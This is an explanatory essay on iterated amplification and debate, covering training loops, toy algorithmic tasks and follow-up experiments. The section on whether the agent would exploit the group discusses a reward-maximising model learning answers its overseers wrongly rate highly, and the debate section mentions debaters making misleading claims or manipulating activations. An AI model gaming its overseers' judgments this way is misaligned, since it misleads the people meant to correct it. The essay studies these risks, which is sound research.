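### Learning from few rewards

The group is also slow, and reinforcement learning needs many rewards. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is meant to address this by having the overseer score only some of the agent's actions, while the agent learns from the unscored ones as well. Christiano's 2017 budget, for example, allowed one judgment for every 10,000 actions.

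*Reward engineering* describes a simple version, in which a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict human judgments and its predictions replace the real ones. The October paper's plan to learn a reward function from the group would need something similar. X could then get a score for every action while the group scored only a few.

How well this works depends on how much information each judgment provides. One reader of Christiano's work on rewards worried that a few scores might not be enough to identify what the overseer wanted. A group judging economic policy, for example, might care about dozens of things that a hundred scores couldn't separate. Christiano acknowledged that the reward for a powerful agent would have to be complicated, partly because it would have to include predictions about long-term consequences. He was happy to use simple formulas as hints, but he did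 not want to replace the reward with one.

### Would the agent exploit the group?

The commenter who counted the people in each round of Christiano's scheme thought amplification was safe if the trained agent imitated the group but unsafe if it maximised the reward the group gave it. He wanted separate names for the two designs. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as that person, while an AI maximising the person's approval might not be.

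Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the scheme, explained in a comment on William_S's post how the reward version could go wrong. Suppose the group mistakenly rates some bad answer very highly. In a long enough training run, X will eventually produce that answer by chance, even if it isn't searching for it. If X gives the answer once in a million tries, for instance, ten million tries will include it about ten times. Each time, the high score makes X more likely to give it again, until X gives it routinely.

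With imitation, that answer is reinforced only if the group itself gives it, and the group may be unlikely to think of an answer that it would rate highly. William_S still thought the problem applied to imitation. The person in the group may search through many answers and pick the one that scores best. This can turn up the same bad answer, which X will then learn to copy. One could tell the person to search less, but that might make the system less capable.

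In response to the general worry, Christiano first suggested keeping X close to a policy that tried to imitate the group. One way to do this is quantilizing, which means choosing at random among, say, the best 1% of the actions the imitator might take, instead of always choosing the best. A disastrous action is then at most a hundred times as likely as it was for the imitator. He also suggested "meeting halfway", and described both ideas as tricky but maybe helpful.

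More importantly, he argued that the group's weaknesses would need fixing anyway. Searching through many actions for the highest-scoring one is a good way to solve problems, and he thought a competitive system would have to do it after training too. Amplification also increases the searching that people do by themselves. He mostly hoped to solve the problem with security amplification, which tries to make a group of copies harder to fool than any one of them. He accepted that this would only remove weaknesses that came from the human, and that the learning process could introduce others.

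The commenter replied that it matters who does the searching. A group can look at the particular problem, decide how many options to consider, and avoid the kinds of answers that might fool it, whereas a training algorithm just tries things, so its designer has to choose the safeguards in advance. This seems right to me, but it favours imitation only if X can learn to imitate the group's careful searches, which *Against mimicry* gives reasons to doubt.

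Later work has weakened the case for relying on closeness to an imitator. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* describes the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. It shows that this constraint can become unreliable for an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted policy.

The block example helps explain why. If a person would never do something, the KL penalty for doing it is infinite. But a predictor with incomplete information about the person might give that action a probability of one in 10,000. The penalty for always doing it is then ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

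Imitation without the added reward still has defenders. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) explain why they think six arguments that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one from Christiano and two from Yudkowsky, are wrong. Their conclusion is about learners that imitate humans, but in later rounds of amplification X has to imitate a group that can do far more than any human, and may be unable to copy it closely.

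## The amplification training loop, step by step

The October 2018 paper combines amplification and distillation in a single training loop. It uses a hand-written program as H and supervised prediction for distillation.

Every question is about a context, a body of information that may be too large for a person to read. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a question about the largest risks in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. X takes in the whole document, while H looks only at small parts of it. Christiano and colleagues hope that H can keep splitting the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the document, until each piece depends on a single fact.

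### One question worked by hand

One of the tasks is to follow a permutation for a given number of steps. A permutation rearranges a set of items, sending no two to the same place. For example, the permutation σ = (1 4 2 7)(3 6)(5 8) sends 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7 and 7 back to 1, and it swaps 3 with 6 and 5 with 8. Here σ(x) is the place x goes in one step, and σⁿ(x) is the place it reaches after n steps. An example question is "What is σ⁵(1)?"

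H has two rules for splitting such questions, one for even numbers of steps and one for odd numbers:

σ²ⁿ(x) = σⁿ(σⁿ(x))

σ²ⁿ⁺¹(x) = σ(σⁿ(σⁿ(x)))

In other words, go half the way, go the same distance again from there, and take one more step if the number is odd. Five steps are two steps, two more, and one more:

| H's subquestion | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is σ²(1)? | X | 2 |
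| What is σ²(2)? | X | 1 |
| What is σ(1)? | Lookup in the context | 4 |

H's final answer is 4. Following the arrows confirms it, since five steps from 1 go through 4, 2, 7 and 1 to 4.

The single-step question is a primitive question, one for which H immediately gets the correct answer from the context without calling X. Each task has its own primitive questions. When the context is a network of points and arrows, for example, H can look up whether an arrow runs from one point to another. Primitive questions are how H and X together get information about the context into their answers. The two-step questions are easy too, but they aren't primitive, so H sends them to X, which can get them wrong.

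The loop stores each worked question as a transcript:

τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

Q is the original question, each Qᵢ is a subquestion, Aᵢ is the reply to it, and A is H's final answer. The designers fix the number of subquestions, k, in advance. The transcript for the example is

(σ⁵(1)?, σ²(1)?, 2, σ²(2)?, 1, σ(1)?, 4, 4).

H has to ask these subquestions in order, because the second contains the answer to the first. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

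    Amplify(H, X, Q):
        for i = 1 to k:
            Qi ← H's next subquestion, given the transcript so far
            if Qi is primitive: Ai ← the correct answer from the context
            otherwise: Ai ← X(Qi)
        A ← H's final answer, given the transcript so far
        return the transcript

### The four processes

Training runs four processes in parallel:

1. Draw a question Q, answer it with H and the current X, and store the transcript.
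2. Train a second model, the human predictor H', on these transcripts. Given the transcript up to some point, H' learns to predict H's next subquestion, or H's final answer.
3. Draw many more questions and answer them in the same way, but with H' in place of H. Keep only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. Train X by supervised learning to produce A when given Q.

H' is used to save H's time. The paper's batch sizes imply tens of millions of question-answer pairs in a full run, and each pair requires several decisions about what to ask or answer.

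H' can learn from much less data because it has much less to learn. For permutations, it has to halve the number of steps, copy X's first reply into the next question, ask for one more lookup if the number was odd, and copy out the last reply. It never has to work out where 1 ends up after five steps. Christiano and colleagues expect the same to hold for realistic tasks, since splitting a task with X's help is easier than doing the task without that help. But their H was a program with fixed rules, so the experiments don't show whether a model could learn a person's messier way of splitting questions.

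H' also needs new transcripts throughout training, because X's replies keep changing. In tasks where H reacts differently to good and bad replies, an H' trained only on early transcripts would have had little practice with good ones. Mistakes by H' go straight into X's training data. If H' copies the wrong number into the second subquestion, X learns from the resulting wrong answer, which H never sees.

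Generating the pairs also takes computing power, since each answer requires between 3 and 10 calls to X and as many to H'. The loop trains X on each pair about ten times before removing it from the dataset, so generating a pair takes about as much computation as training on it, and the total per question is roughly double that of ordinary supervised learning. The experiments took no longer in practice, because a separate machine generated the data in parallel.

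*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) compares the loop to a recursive algorithm, which solves a problem by calling itself on smaller versions of it. Learning the answers to the easiest questions corresponds to the base case, and learning to split harder questions corresponds to the recursive step. In the paper's version, a single model learns both.

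### How ability spreads from easy questions to hard ones

While X is untrained, it might reply 6 when H asks for σ²(1). H then asks for σ²(6) and gets another random reply. H's final answer is therefore almost certainly wrong, but X still trains on it.

But H doesn't need X for two or three steps, because lookups are enough. To find σ²(1), H looks up σ(1) = 4 and then σ(4) = 2. So once H' has learned the routine, the training data contains correct answers to these questions, however bad X is. X learns them, which makes its replies useful for questions about four to seven steps, and so on:

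| Steps in the question | What H asks X | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Nothing | 2 or 3 |
| 4–7 | Two questions about 2–3 steps | 0 or 1 |
| 8–15 | Two questions about 4–7 steps | 0 or 1 |
| 16–31 | Two questions about 8–15 steps | 0 or 1 |
| 32–63 | Two questions about 16–31 steps | 0 or 1 |

The training questions include all these lengths from the beginning. The answers in each row become reliable once X is good at the questions in the row above, so nobody has to decide when training should move down a row.

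The easiest training questions need only lookups, and the rest need at most two calls to X and one lookup. If H split a 63-step question into single steps instead of calling X, it would need 63 lookups.

The designers gave each row of the table about a fifth of the training questions. If they had chosen the number of steps uniformly between 2 and 63, more than half of the questions would have come from the bottom row, and only about 3% would have been about two or three steps. X would then have trained on very few of these short questions, which the longer ones depend on.

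OpenAI described amplification as building a training signal "from scratch". For permutations, the signal comes from single-step lookups and H's two rules for combining them.

### How errors compound

Errors spread in the same way. Suppose X is right 98% of the time on two-step questions. A five-step question needs two of these answers, so if X's errors are independent, both are right with probability

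0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.96.

Suppose H asks for σ²(1) and X answers 8 instead of 2. H next asks for σ²(8), and X correctly answers 8, since σ(8) = 5 and σ(5) = 8. H then looks up σ(8) and reports 5 instead of 4. H can't notice the mistake, because 5 is a possible answer and H can't see the whole permutation. The pair (σ⁵(1)?, 5) then goes into X's training data.

Small copying errors on easy questions could compound into much larger errors over the five rows of the table. Suppose that H' makes no mistakes, that X reproduces a fraction c of the correct answers it trains on, and that two wrong answers never cancel out. X's accuracy on the easiest questions is then c. In the next row, the training answers are right with probability c², and X reproduces a fraction c of those, so its accuracy is c³. In the remaining rows, its accuracy is c⁷, c¹⁵ and c³¹. If c is 98%, X gets only about 53% of the hardest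 questions right. If c is 99.9%, it gets about 97%. X therefore has to learn the easy questions almost perfectly before it can be reliable on the hard ones.

The errors aren't permanent. When X gets better at two-step questions, the answers it trains on for five-step questions also improve, and the loop removes old question-answer pairs after about ten uses.

Christiano and colleagues measured both effects on the permutation task. In each row, H' and X together were slightly less accurate than X alone was in the row above. X alone was always less accurate than H' and X together on the same questions, which they attribute to X learning to imitate the joint system.

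A student can make fewer errors than its teacher, though, if the teacher's errors are random slips and the student learns the most common answer to each kind of question. But the errors in this loop come largely from X. If X consistently gets some two-step question wrong, every longer question that depends on it will get a consistently wrong answer, and X will learn that answer.

Later work with pretrained models found that students could outperform their teachers. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* describes training GPT-4 on language tasks using a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2. When the method encouraged GPT-4 to disagree with its supervisor where GPT-4 was confident, the trained model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A likely reason is that GPT-4 already had most of the relevant abilities, and the weak supervisor only had to show it which task to do. The X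 of 2018 started without such abilities, so it had to learn how to follow a permutation from the same answers that contained the errors.

### Keeping the training stable

A system that trains on its own answers can easily become unstable. A bad update to X makes its replies worse, which makes the next training answers worse, which can lead to another bad update. Christiano and colleagues reduced this risk by not using the latest version of X as H's helper. The helper's weights are instead an average of X's weights over roughly the last 1,000 batches, where a batch is the set of examples that training uses for one update. This is called Polyak averaging. A common way to do it is to update the average after every batch by

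new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weights.

One bad update then hardly changes the helper. The helper is slightly out of date, but a full run lasts between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so 1,000 batches are at most 1% of it. Early experiments suggested that averaging made training more stable, and it didn't slow learning much. The paper compares the helper to the target network in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns partly from its own predictions of future reward. The target network is an older or slower-changing copy that supplies those predictions, so they change more slowly than the network being trained.

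Training also follows a curriculum that starts with small problems and moves to larger ones. The first permutations have 8 elements, like the one in the example, and the last have 64. The maximum size increases whenever X correctly predicts at least 85% of the answers in its dataset. Half of the new problems are at the current maximum size, and the others range from 8 up to that size, so X continues to train on small problems. X's accuracy drops after each increase and then recovers, which gives its learning curve a sawtooth shape.

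The 85% threshold measures X's agreement with the answers that H' and X produced. The curriculum therefore doesn't need an answer key, which a real application wouldn't have. But X could also pass the threshold by agreeing with wrong answers.

The calculation leaves out "?", the answer H gives when the replies to its subquestions are inconsistent or inconclusive. For example, suppose H asks for the first point on the route between two places, and X names a point that isn't next to the start. H can check this with a lookup, so it answers "?" instead of giving a distance based on a bad reply. X learns to predict "?" easily, so if these answers counted, it could move on to larger problems before learning to solve the smaller ones.

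The curriculum is separate from amplification. Even ordinary supervised learning, which was given the correct answers, needed one to learn these tasks in a reasonable time. But the curriculum makes the experiments easier than a real application would be, because a permutation has an obvious measure of size. It is less clear how to order transit systems or economic policies from small to large.

### The network

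X is a small Transformer, the same kind of network as GPT and BERT, but with no pretraining. Its attention mechanism lets it combine information from different parts of its input. Christiano and colleagues copied the standard design where they could, because they were studying the training process and not trying to improve the network. They trained a new model for each task, as Evans and colleagues point out, so the network that learned permutations had no training on graphs.

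X reads the context as a set of facts. A permutation of eight numbers is eight facts, one for where each number goes. X represents each number by two letters from a to h, which is enough for 64 numbers. If "ab" stood for 1 and "ce" for 4, the fact that 1 goes to 4 would be "abce". The number of steps is in binary, so five is 101. In all the tasks, X works with a vocabulary of 10 to 30 symbols and between 8 and 128 facts at a time. The order of the facts doesn't matter, so X gets no information about their positions.

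X works in two phases:

- Six layers of the network process the facts together and produce an encoding of the context. Each fact can draw on all the others.
- Three more layers take in a question and draw on this encoding. A final part of the network writes the answer one symbol at a time, either choosing a symbol from the vocabulary or copying one from the context.

Each layer represents a fact or a question as a list of 512 numbers. Calculating from these dimensions gives roughly 28 million adjustable weights across the nine layers.

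Splitting the work this way made training about ten times faster. Most of the computation goes into encoding the context, and X can reuse one encoding for many questions, including the subquestions that H' generates. By the end of training, each batch had 50 contexts with 64 or 128 questions about each. X processes the questions in a batch separately, so its answer to one doesn't depend on the others.

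H' is also a Transformer, but its input is only the questions and replies in the transcript so far. Like H, it never sees the whole context. It can copy symbols from earlier in the transcript, which is most of what the permutation task requires. In the example, H' can write "What is σ²(2)?" by copying the 2 from X's reply, without having learned anything about that number.

### Why the decomposition is discarded

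After training, X answers in one pass, without H, H' or any subquestions. Running H's rules directly as a recursive algorithm would be inefficient for all of the tasks, and X may find a better method. In the example, 1 belongs to a cycle of four numbers, so every four steps lead back to 1. Sixty-one steps are fifteen full cycles plus one step, so σ⁶¹(1) is the same as σ(1), which is 4. H's rules never use cycles, and H could spot one only by looking up the facts one at a time. X has the whole permutation in its input, so it could learn such a shortcut, although the paper doesn't establish what method X learned.

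A single pass through the model may not be enough. Evans and colleagues give the example of multiplying large whole numbers. A person can split 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and keep splitting until only simple multiplications remain. A small, simple neural network can't learn to do large multiplications in one pass, even when it trains on correct answers, and training on its own answers generally makes learning harder. So the loop can fail even if H splits every question perfectly. More generally, no model can be expected to compress every exponentially large tree of calls into one call.

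Evans and colleagues don't think this makes the method useless, because a good approximation may be enough. AlphaZero's network, for example, plays very well without playing perfectly. They suggest also using amplification after training, as AlphaZero does with its search. The model would answer easy questions directly and break hard ones into subquestions. This would keep some of the decomposition that the October 2018 experiments discarded, but hard questions would take more computation.

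## The five algorithmic tasks and what they showed

The October 2018 experiments used five tasks, one of which was following a permutation. Christiano and colleagues chose puzzles that a short program could break into subquestions, so that the program could stand in for H, the human expert.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k steps? | Go half the way, then the same distance again | 7,000 |
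| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x? | Find the two values x depends on and combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | Split the pattern into two narrower ones and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing x? | Find a point nearer the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

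All five tasks have known direct solutions. OpenAI explained that the researchers pretended not to know these solutions, to simulate a situation where a person can piece a solution together but can't supply it directly.

### Sequential assignments, wildcard search and union find

The sequential assignments task resembles a spreadsheet. There are up to 64 variables, and each one either has a fixed value from 1 to 8 or gets its value from two earlier variables through a function f. The context lists the definitions and the values of f. Suppose it includes these facts:

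- a := 3, b := 5, c := f(a, b), d := f(c, a)
- f(3, 5) = 2, f(2, 3) = 7

To find d, H looks up its definition and asks X for the values of c and a. If X is right, it returns 2 and 3, and H looks up f(2, 3) and answers 7. At the largest size, eight of the 64 variables have fixed values, which H can read from the definitions. X can learn those first, then the variables that depend on them.

In wildcard search, the context gives a function that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. Each question is a pattern in which a star can stand for either digit. The pattern `0**1*0` matches eight strings, and X must add up their values. H replaces the first star with 0 and asks X about `00*1*0`, then replaces it with 1 and asks about `01*1*0`, and adds the two replies. When the pattern has only one star, both subquestions are about single strings, so H can look up the values. A pattern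 of six stars would take 64 lookups, but with a trained X it takes two questions and an addition. The training questions have between one and six stars in equal proportions, so about a sixth of them need only lookups.

Union find takes its name from a standard method of tracking which items belong to the same group. Here the context is a set of points connected into separate trees, eight of them at the largest size, with one labelled point in each tree. Given a point x, X has to find the label of its tree. If x is the labelled point, H looks up the label. Otherwise, H asks X for a point y on the way from x to the labelled point, then asks for the label of y's tree. The answer is the same because x and y are in the same tree, but y is closer to the labelled point. X also has to learn to name points on the way and to say how far away the labelled point is. Christiano and his co-authors don't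 give all the rules for this task, but they describe them as similar to those for shortest path.

### Shortest path

In the shortest-path task, the context is a network of up to 64 points with twice as many arrows between them. X has to answer two kinds of question, one about the distance from x to y and one about the first point on the way there. H has a procedure for each:

What is the distance from x to y?
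        If there is an arrow from x to y, answer 1.
        z ← X's reply to "What is the first point on the path from x to y?"
        If there is no arrow from x to z, answer "?".
        d ← X's reply to "What is the distance from z to y?"
        Answer d + 1.

To find the first point on the path from x to y, the procedure puts the same question to X, the agent being trained, and takes the reply as one candidate, z. It then chooses at random whether the second candidate, w, will be X's reply to the question a second time or a random neighbour of x. If x has an arrow to neither candidate, the procedure answers with a random neighbour of x. If x has an arrow to only one of them, it answers with that one. If x has arrows to both, it queries X for how far each is from y and answers with the closer one.

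(In the last step, the paper has H ask for the distances from z, but this must be a slip for y, the destination.)

In the second procedure, H begins by asking X the question H is trying to answer. H treats the reply as a guess, checks whether it is possible, and compares it with an alternative. H's answer can therefore be better than X's guess, even though the procedure looks circular.

For example, suppose there are arrows from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, and from E to D. The shortest path from A to D goes through B and has two arrows, while the path through C has three. When H asks twice for the first point on the path from A to D, an untrained X might reply E both times. H finds no arrow from A to E, so it picks a random neighbour of A, perhaps C. C is the wrong answer, but A does lead to it, and X learns to name points that A leads to. H's lookups also teach X that the distances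 from B to D and from E to D are both 1.

Later, X might reply C, and H might draw B as the alternative. A has arrows to both, so H asks X for the distance from each to D. If X replies 1 for B and 2 for C, H answers B, and X trains on that answer. Choosing B instead of C also improves X's answers about distance, because H now puts the distance from A to D at 2 instead of 3.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the guesses could improve. Suppose x has two neighbours, one of them better, and X names the better one with probability p and otherwise names the worse one. Suppose also that X always gets the distances right, and that H is equally likely to ask X again or draw a random neighbour. Then w is the better neighbour with probability p/2 + 1/4. H gives the worse answer only if z and w are both the worse neighbour, so it gives the better answer with probability

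1 − (1 − p)(3/4 − p/2).

If X learns to give each answer as often as H does, H's accuracy becomes the new p. If X starts out always wrong, p rises from 0 to 25%, then to 53%, 77%, 92% and 98%. This depends on X giving varied answers. If X always gave its most common answer, it would still name the worse neighbour after the first round, because H names the better one only a quarter of the time in that round.

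X first learns the distances between points that an arrow connects directly, and longer distances become reliable once the shorter ones are. In a network of N points, the chance that an arrow leads from one randomly chosen point to another is about 2/N. That is 25% with 8 points and 3% with 64, so starting with small networks gives X many more of the easiest questions.

Evans and colleagues compare the method to a standard rule from dynamic programming, which builds long shortest paths from shorter ones. The standard rule tries every neighbour and keeps the best, while H compares just two candidates at a time. This makes shortest path the closest of the five tasks to AlphaGo Zero's search, although H has no final score to use.

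Shortest path and union find needed the most calls to H. This is probably because H's next step in these tasks depends on X's replies, so H' has to learn several different responses. In the permutation task, by contrast, H asks the same sequence of questions whether the replies are right or wrong.

### The comparison with supervised learning

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning on correct answers. They tested both on new problems, a third at the largest size, a third at the smallest and a third in between. Amplification learned all five tasks with "at worst a modest slowdown", measured in training steps.

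The goal was to match supervised learning, not beat it, because amplification trains without being given the correct answers. Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question, so if a task took 20% more steps than with supervised learning, for example, it would take about 2.4 times as much computation.

The table lists far fewer calls to H than the tens of millions of correct answers that supervised learning needed. However, X learned from many more examples than the 7,000 calls to H for permutations. A run of 100,000 batches, with up to 3,200 questions per batch and each question-answer pair used about ten times, could go through as many as 32 million different pairs.

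H' and X generated these pairs, so amplification saved the expert's time, but it didn't reduce the amount of data X needed. This is a good trade if an expert's time is expensive and computing power is cheap.

Other researchers have had limited means to check the results. Christiano and Shlegeris did not intend their released code for reproducing the paper, and they warned readers not to expect it to run. In *rmoehn/amplification*, rmoehn describes a working version made with William Saunders. A tiny model gets close to 100% on the permutation task after about 4,000 steps, which takes around 25 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. This supports the basic result for a small version of one task.

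### What the simplifications leave open

Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that because H was a program, the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks into simpler ones. A program can apply the same rules thousands of times, but people sometimes misunderstand a question or change their minds about what matters. H' would have to learn from examples that include these mistakes and inconsistencies.

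The tasks also had known correct answers, so X's accuracy was easy to measure. Accuracy on economic policy couldn't be measured this way. The experiments therefore don't show that a designer without correct answers to check against could tell a successful run from one in which X and H' had learned the same mistakes.

The researchers also used the true answers to design the network. They chose settings such as the learning rate from early supervised experiments, and added batch normalisation because it improved the results. X never trained on the true answers during amplification, but its design had already worked well with them. Nobody could run those supervised experiments on a task beyond human scale. If X then failed, it would be hard to tell whether H had split the questions badly or the network couldn't learn the task.

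All the training was supervised, so the results don't show whether X would learn as reliably from the group's scores as from the group's answers. They also don't test Wei Dai's worry that X would find answers the group wrongly rates highly.

Finally, the training questions already covered everything H would ask. Splitting a wildcard pattern produces narrower wildcard patterns, and splitting a question about distance produces other questions about the same network. For a realistic task, the designer would have to supplement the questions people care about with all their subquestions, and the subquestions of those. The mix also matters because it determines how the model uses its limited capacity. The experiments don't show that anyone could construct such a mix for a broad task, or that a single model could learn it, since each X learned only one kind of puzzle.

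The puzzles also made it easy to know when to stop splitting questions, because H could look up the answers to primitive ones. Splitting a question about a transit system eventually leads to facts too, but many of them are estimates that somebody could dispute.

### The argument that people can split real tasks

Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification will probably work on real tasks anyway, and use the choice between two transit designs to show how. H could ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what might go wrong with each. Each of these questions has further parts:

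- **Usefulness:** Which routes or groups of passengers does each design serve badly? How many people use the current system, and how much of the apparent trend comes from errors in measurement? How often will the new system break down?
- **Cost:** What did comparable projects cost, and how does this one differ? How much disruption will construction cause? What interest will the city pay on its debt?

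Some of the parts are value judgments, such as how to weigh present costs against costs in the distant future, and X is supposed to learn these from H. OpenAI gives a shorter example about defending a computer network, where H asks about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact.

Splitting a task among copies of X needn't be efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. Christiano and colleagues also point out that people often achieve more in organisations than they could alone, and that copies of X should be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers to protect or office politics.

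This is a reasonable argument for trying the method, but not evidence that it works. Nobody trained an X on transit systems, and the list of subquestions doesn't show that answering them leads to a better choice of design. Christiano and his co-authors write that a copy of X will do better with the subanswers than without them, but that is true only if the subanswers are good enough and X uses them sensibly. A confident but wrong estimate of construction costs could make the final judgment worse than a quick guess.

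Distillation also has to preserve small improvements. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale and each group were 10% better than X. If X learned everything the group could do, its ability would roughly double in seven rounds. But if X lost 10% of the group's ability each time it learned from the group, each round would multiply its ability by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it would slowly get worse. The toy experiments show that X can keep enough of the improvement when H's rules are exact and the network suits the task.

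Another weakness of the comparison with organisations is that X, the agent trained in the 2018 amplification experiments, started with no knowledge. People who join a transit agency can already read a budget and understand what a bus is for, so dividing up the work lets them combine what they know.

### Plans for mathematics and computer programs

In July 2019, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller proposed projects that would have removed some of these simplifications. They wanted a single model to learn many ways of splitting problems, including problems in ordinary language. They knew of no published research that had applied amplification to such problems.

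One project was about school mathematics. For example, suppose g(y) = y − 2 and f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³, and the question asks for the derivative of f at x = 1. A solver can split this into three parts:

1. Write f as a polynomial: 3x³ + x² − 2x.
2. Differentiate it: 9x² + 2x − 2.
3. Set x to 1, which gives 9.

Each part needs a different skill, unlike the halves of a permutation question. Evans and colleagues suggested using an existing collection of computer-generated problems in algebra, calculus, probability and number theory. A Transformer with 30 million weights, about the size of the 2018 X, had already learned from the correct answers. It solved 76% of new problems similar to its training problems, and 50% of those that used larger numbers or otherwise went beyond the training range.

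Evans and colleagues hoped that amplification would do better on the harder problems, since a model could split a large problem into pieces of a familiar size. They also wanted to see whether it could learn from far fewer correct answers. But amplification would need a source of splits. A program could produce them by running the problem generator in reverse, though these might not be the most useful for training. Human experts could provide them instead, but the researchers doubted that people's usual ways of solving problems would work best, so the experts might need training too.

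The other project built on neural program interpretation, which trains a network to reproduce a computer program's internal steps as well as its results. Programs split their work into procedures that call other procedures, so they provide many ready-made examples for amplification. Earlier researchers had taught networks to follow programs for addition and sorting. Evans and colleagues also wanted to distill a long computation into a single call to the network. They expected this to be difficult, especially for inputs unlike the network's training data. A third project would have studied how to use a model's uncertainty to decide when it should work through the steps instead of answering in a single call.

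The plans don't seem to have led to any published experiments. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller wrote that they weren't working on the projects and hoped to find collaborators. In October 2019, Ought, the non-profit where Stuhlmüller worked, still described them as ideas for interested researchers. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists the plans as a technical report but includes no paper carrying them out. Ought later turned to evaluating arguments, forecasting, and a research assistant called Elicit.

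### Later attempts at real questions

Ought tested related ideas with people and with language models, as *What we do and why* (2019) describes. In Ought's early experiments, participants broke a task into parts, delegated the parts to others and combined the results. Ought found that tasks of any interesting complexity needed extremely large trees of subtasks.

Ought then tried splitting up the evaluation of answers. A judge who could read only 650 characters had to decide which of two experts was describing a music review honestly, and could ask them questions. Other judges evaluated the answers to those questions in the same way. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 participants, and still hadn't produced an answer after more than two months. It had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

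This makes the toy tasks look unusually convenient, though it doesn't refute the argument about transit systems, because distillation is supposed to make such large trees unnecessary. Splitting a permutation question takes one line of algebra, whereas Ought found it hard to find good strategies for a music review and concluded that a few people would need to concentrate on the problem.

Saunders also led experiments at Ought that trained GPT-2, a pretrained language model, to split questions. Given a question such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?", one system broke it into parts, searched Google for the answers and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions in its dataset correctly.

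Another model learned to split estimation questions into steps. To estimate how many cells a tiny species of frog has, for example, it should split the question into finding the frog's volume, finding a cell's volume, and dividing the first by the second. Its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and only after Ought had put the examples into a very rigid format. That figure may understate how useful the model was, since there can be several good ways to split a question. Splitting these questions was much harder than what H' had to do in the permutation task. Ought called the results weak initial evidence that the approach was promising.

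Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) provided stronger evidence that splitting helps with real questions in *Iterated Decomposition*. They built programs that made several calls to a language model, found the parts that failed, and improved them by splitting them further, adding context or having the model reason step by step. Compared with less divided versions, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% at judging whether participants had kept to a treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers in language processing.

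These gains support the claim that a person can combine several calls to a model into a program that does better than a simpler use of the model. However, the researchers could check the answers to these tasks, and the models could already read a medical paper. The gains are also evidence only about the amplification half of the method, because the programs made the separate calls instead of first training a model to answer in one step.

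## Debate: self-play agents, a learned judge and experiments without language

Debaters have no answer to copy, unlike X in amplification, which always has one, even if it is bad. Irving and colleagues planned to train debaters by self-play, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaGo Zero, using who won as the training signal.

### Training the debaters

Each round of training is one debate between two agents, Alice and Bob, who may give the same answer to the question. After the judge picks a winner, reinforcement learning adjusts each debater to make it more likely to win future debates. After training, the debaters no longer need to argue, because the user only wants the answer.

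Alice and Bob can share one set of weights, which keeps them evenly matched. If Alice were much stronger, she might be able to tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. Nobody assigns them sides, so neither has to lie.

Self-play also adjusts the difficulty to the agents' skill. If the weights start out random, Alice only has to be better than a random debater to beat Bob. As she improves, Bob faces a harder opponent and has to improve too. The amplification experiments needed a schedule of growing problem sizes to get a similar effect.

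But this works only if the judge can tell which of two very weak debaters is less weak. A Go game between two random players still has a winner, but two untrained debaters would give the judge no basis for choosing between them. The verdicts would be close to random, so the debaters would learn little from them. Irving and colleagues mention a variation that could help, in which the debaters are trained on statements that people wrote, but they suggest it as a way to bring debate closer to amplification rather than as a way to get training started.

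Sharing weights doesn't make the game completely even, since one debater speaks first. If this mattered, the two could make their statements simultaneously, or the judge could compare two debates in which they swap places. A third option is to give one debater extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second, but the judge would then have to give scores instead of just naming a winner.

Scores might also discourage reckless play. A Go player who is behind may start a large fight that lowers the expected score but offers some chance of winning. A losing debater has the same incentive to gamble, either by searching for an obscure argument that happens to be right or by making a misleading claim that the opponent might miss. If the judge gave Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the negative of it, a gamble that lowered Alice's expected score would also lower her average reward.

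Irving and colleagues also considered letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers its network computes while producing a statement. Bob could then easily tell if Alice was lying on purpose, but he would still have to convince the judge. Training would have to treat these activations as fixed inputs. Otherwise, Alice could learn to adjust her own activations to make Bob argue badly.

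### The learned judge

Self-play can take millions of games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days, and judging that many debates at five minutes each would take one person about 200 years of full-time work. Under the debate proposal, people would therefore judge some of the debates, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would judge the rest.

Irving and colleagues expected the reward model to need less data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. In the holiday example, Alice has to think of the passport, out of everything that could go wrong with a trip to Bali, while the judge only has to see that a traveller without a passport can't go. The reward model could therefore be less capable than the debaters. One could check how well it was doing by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

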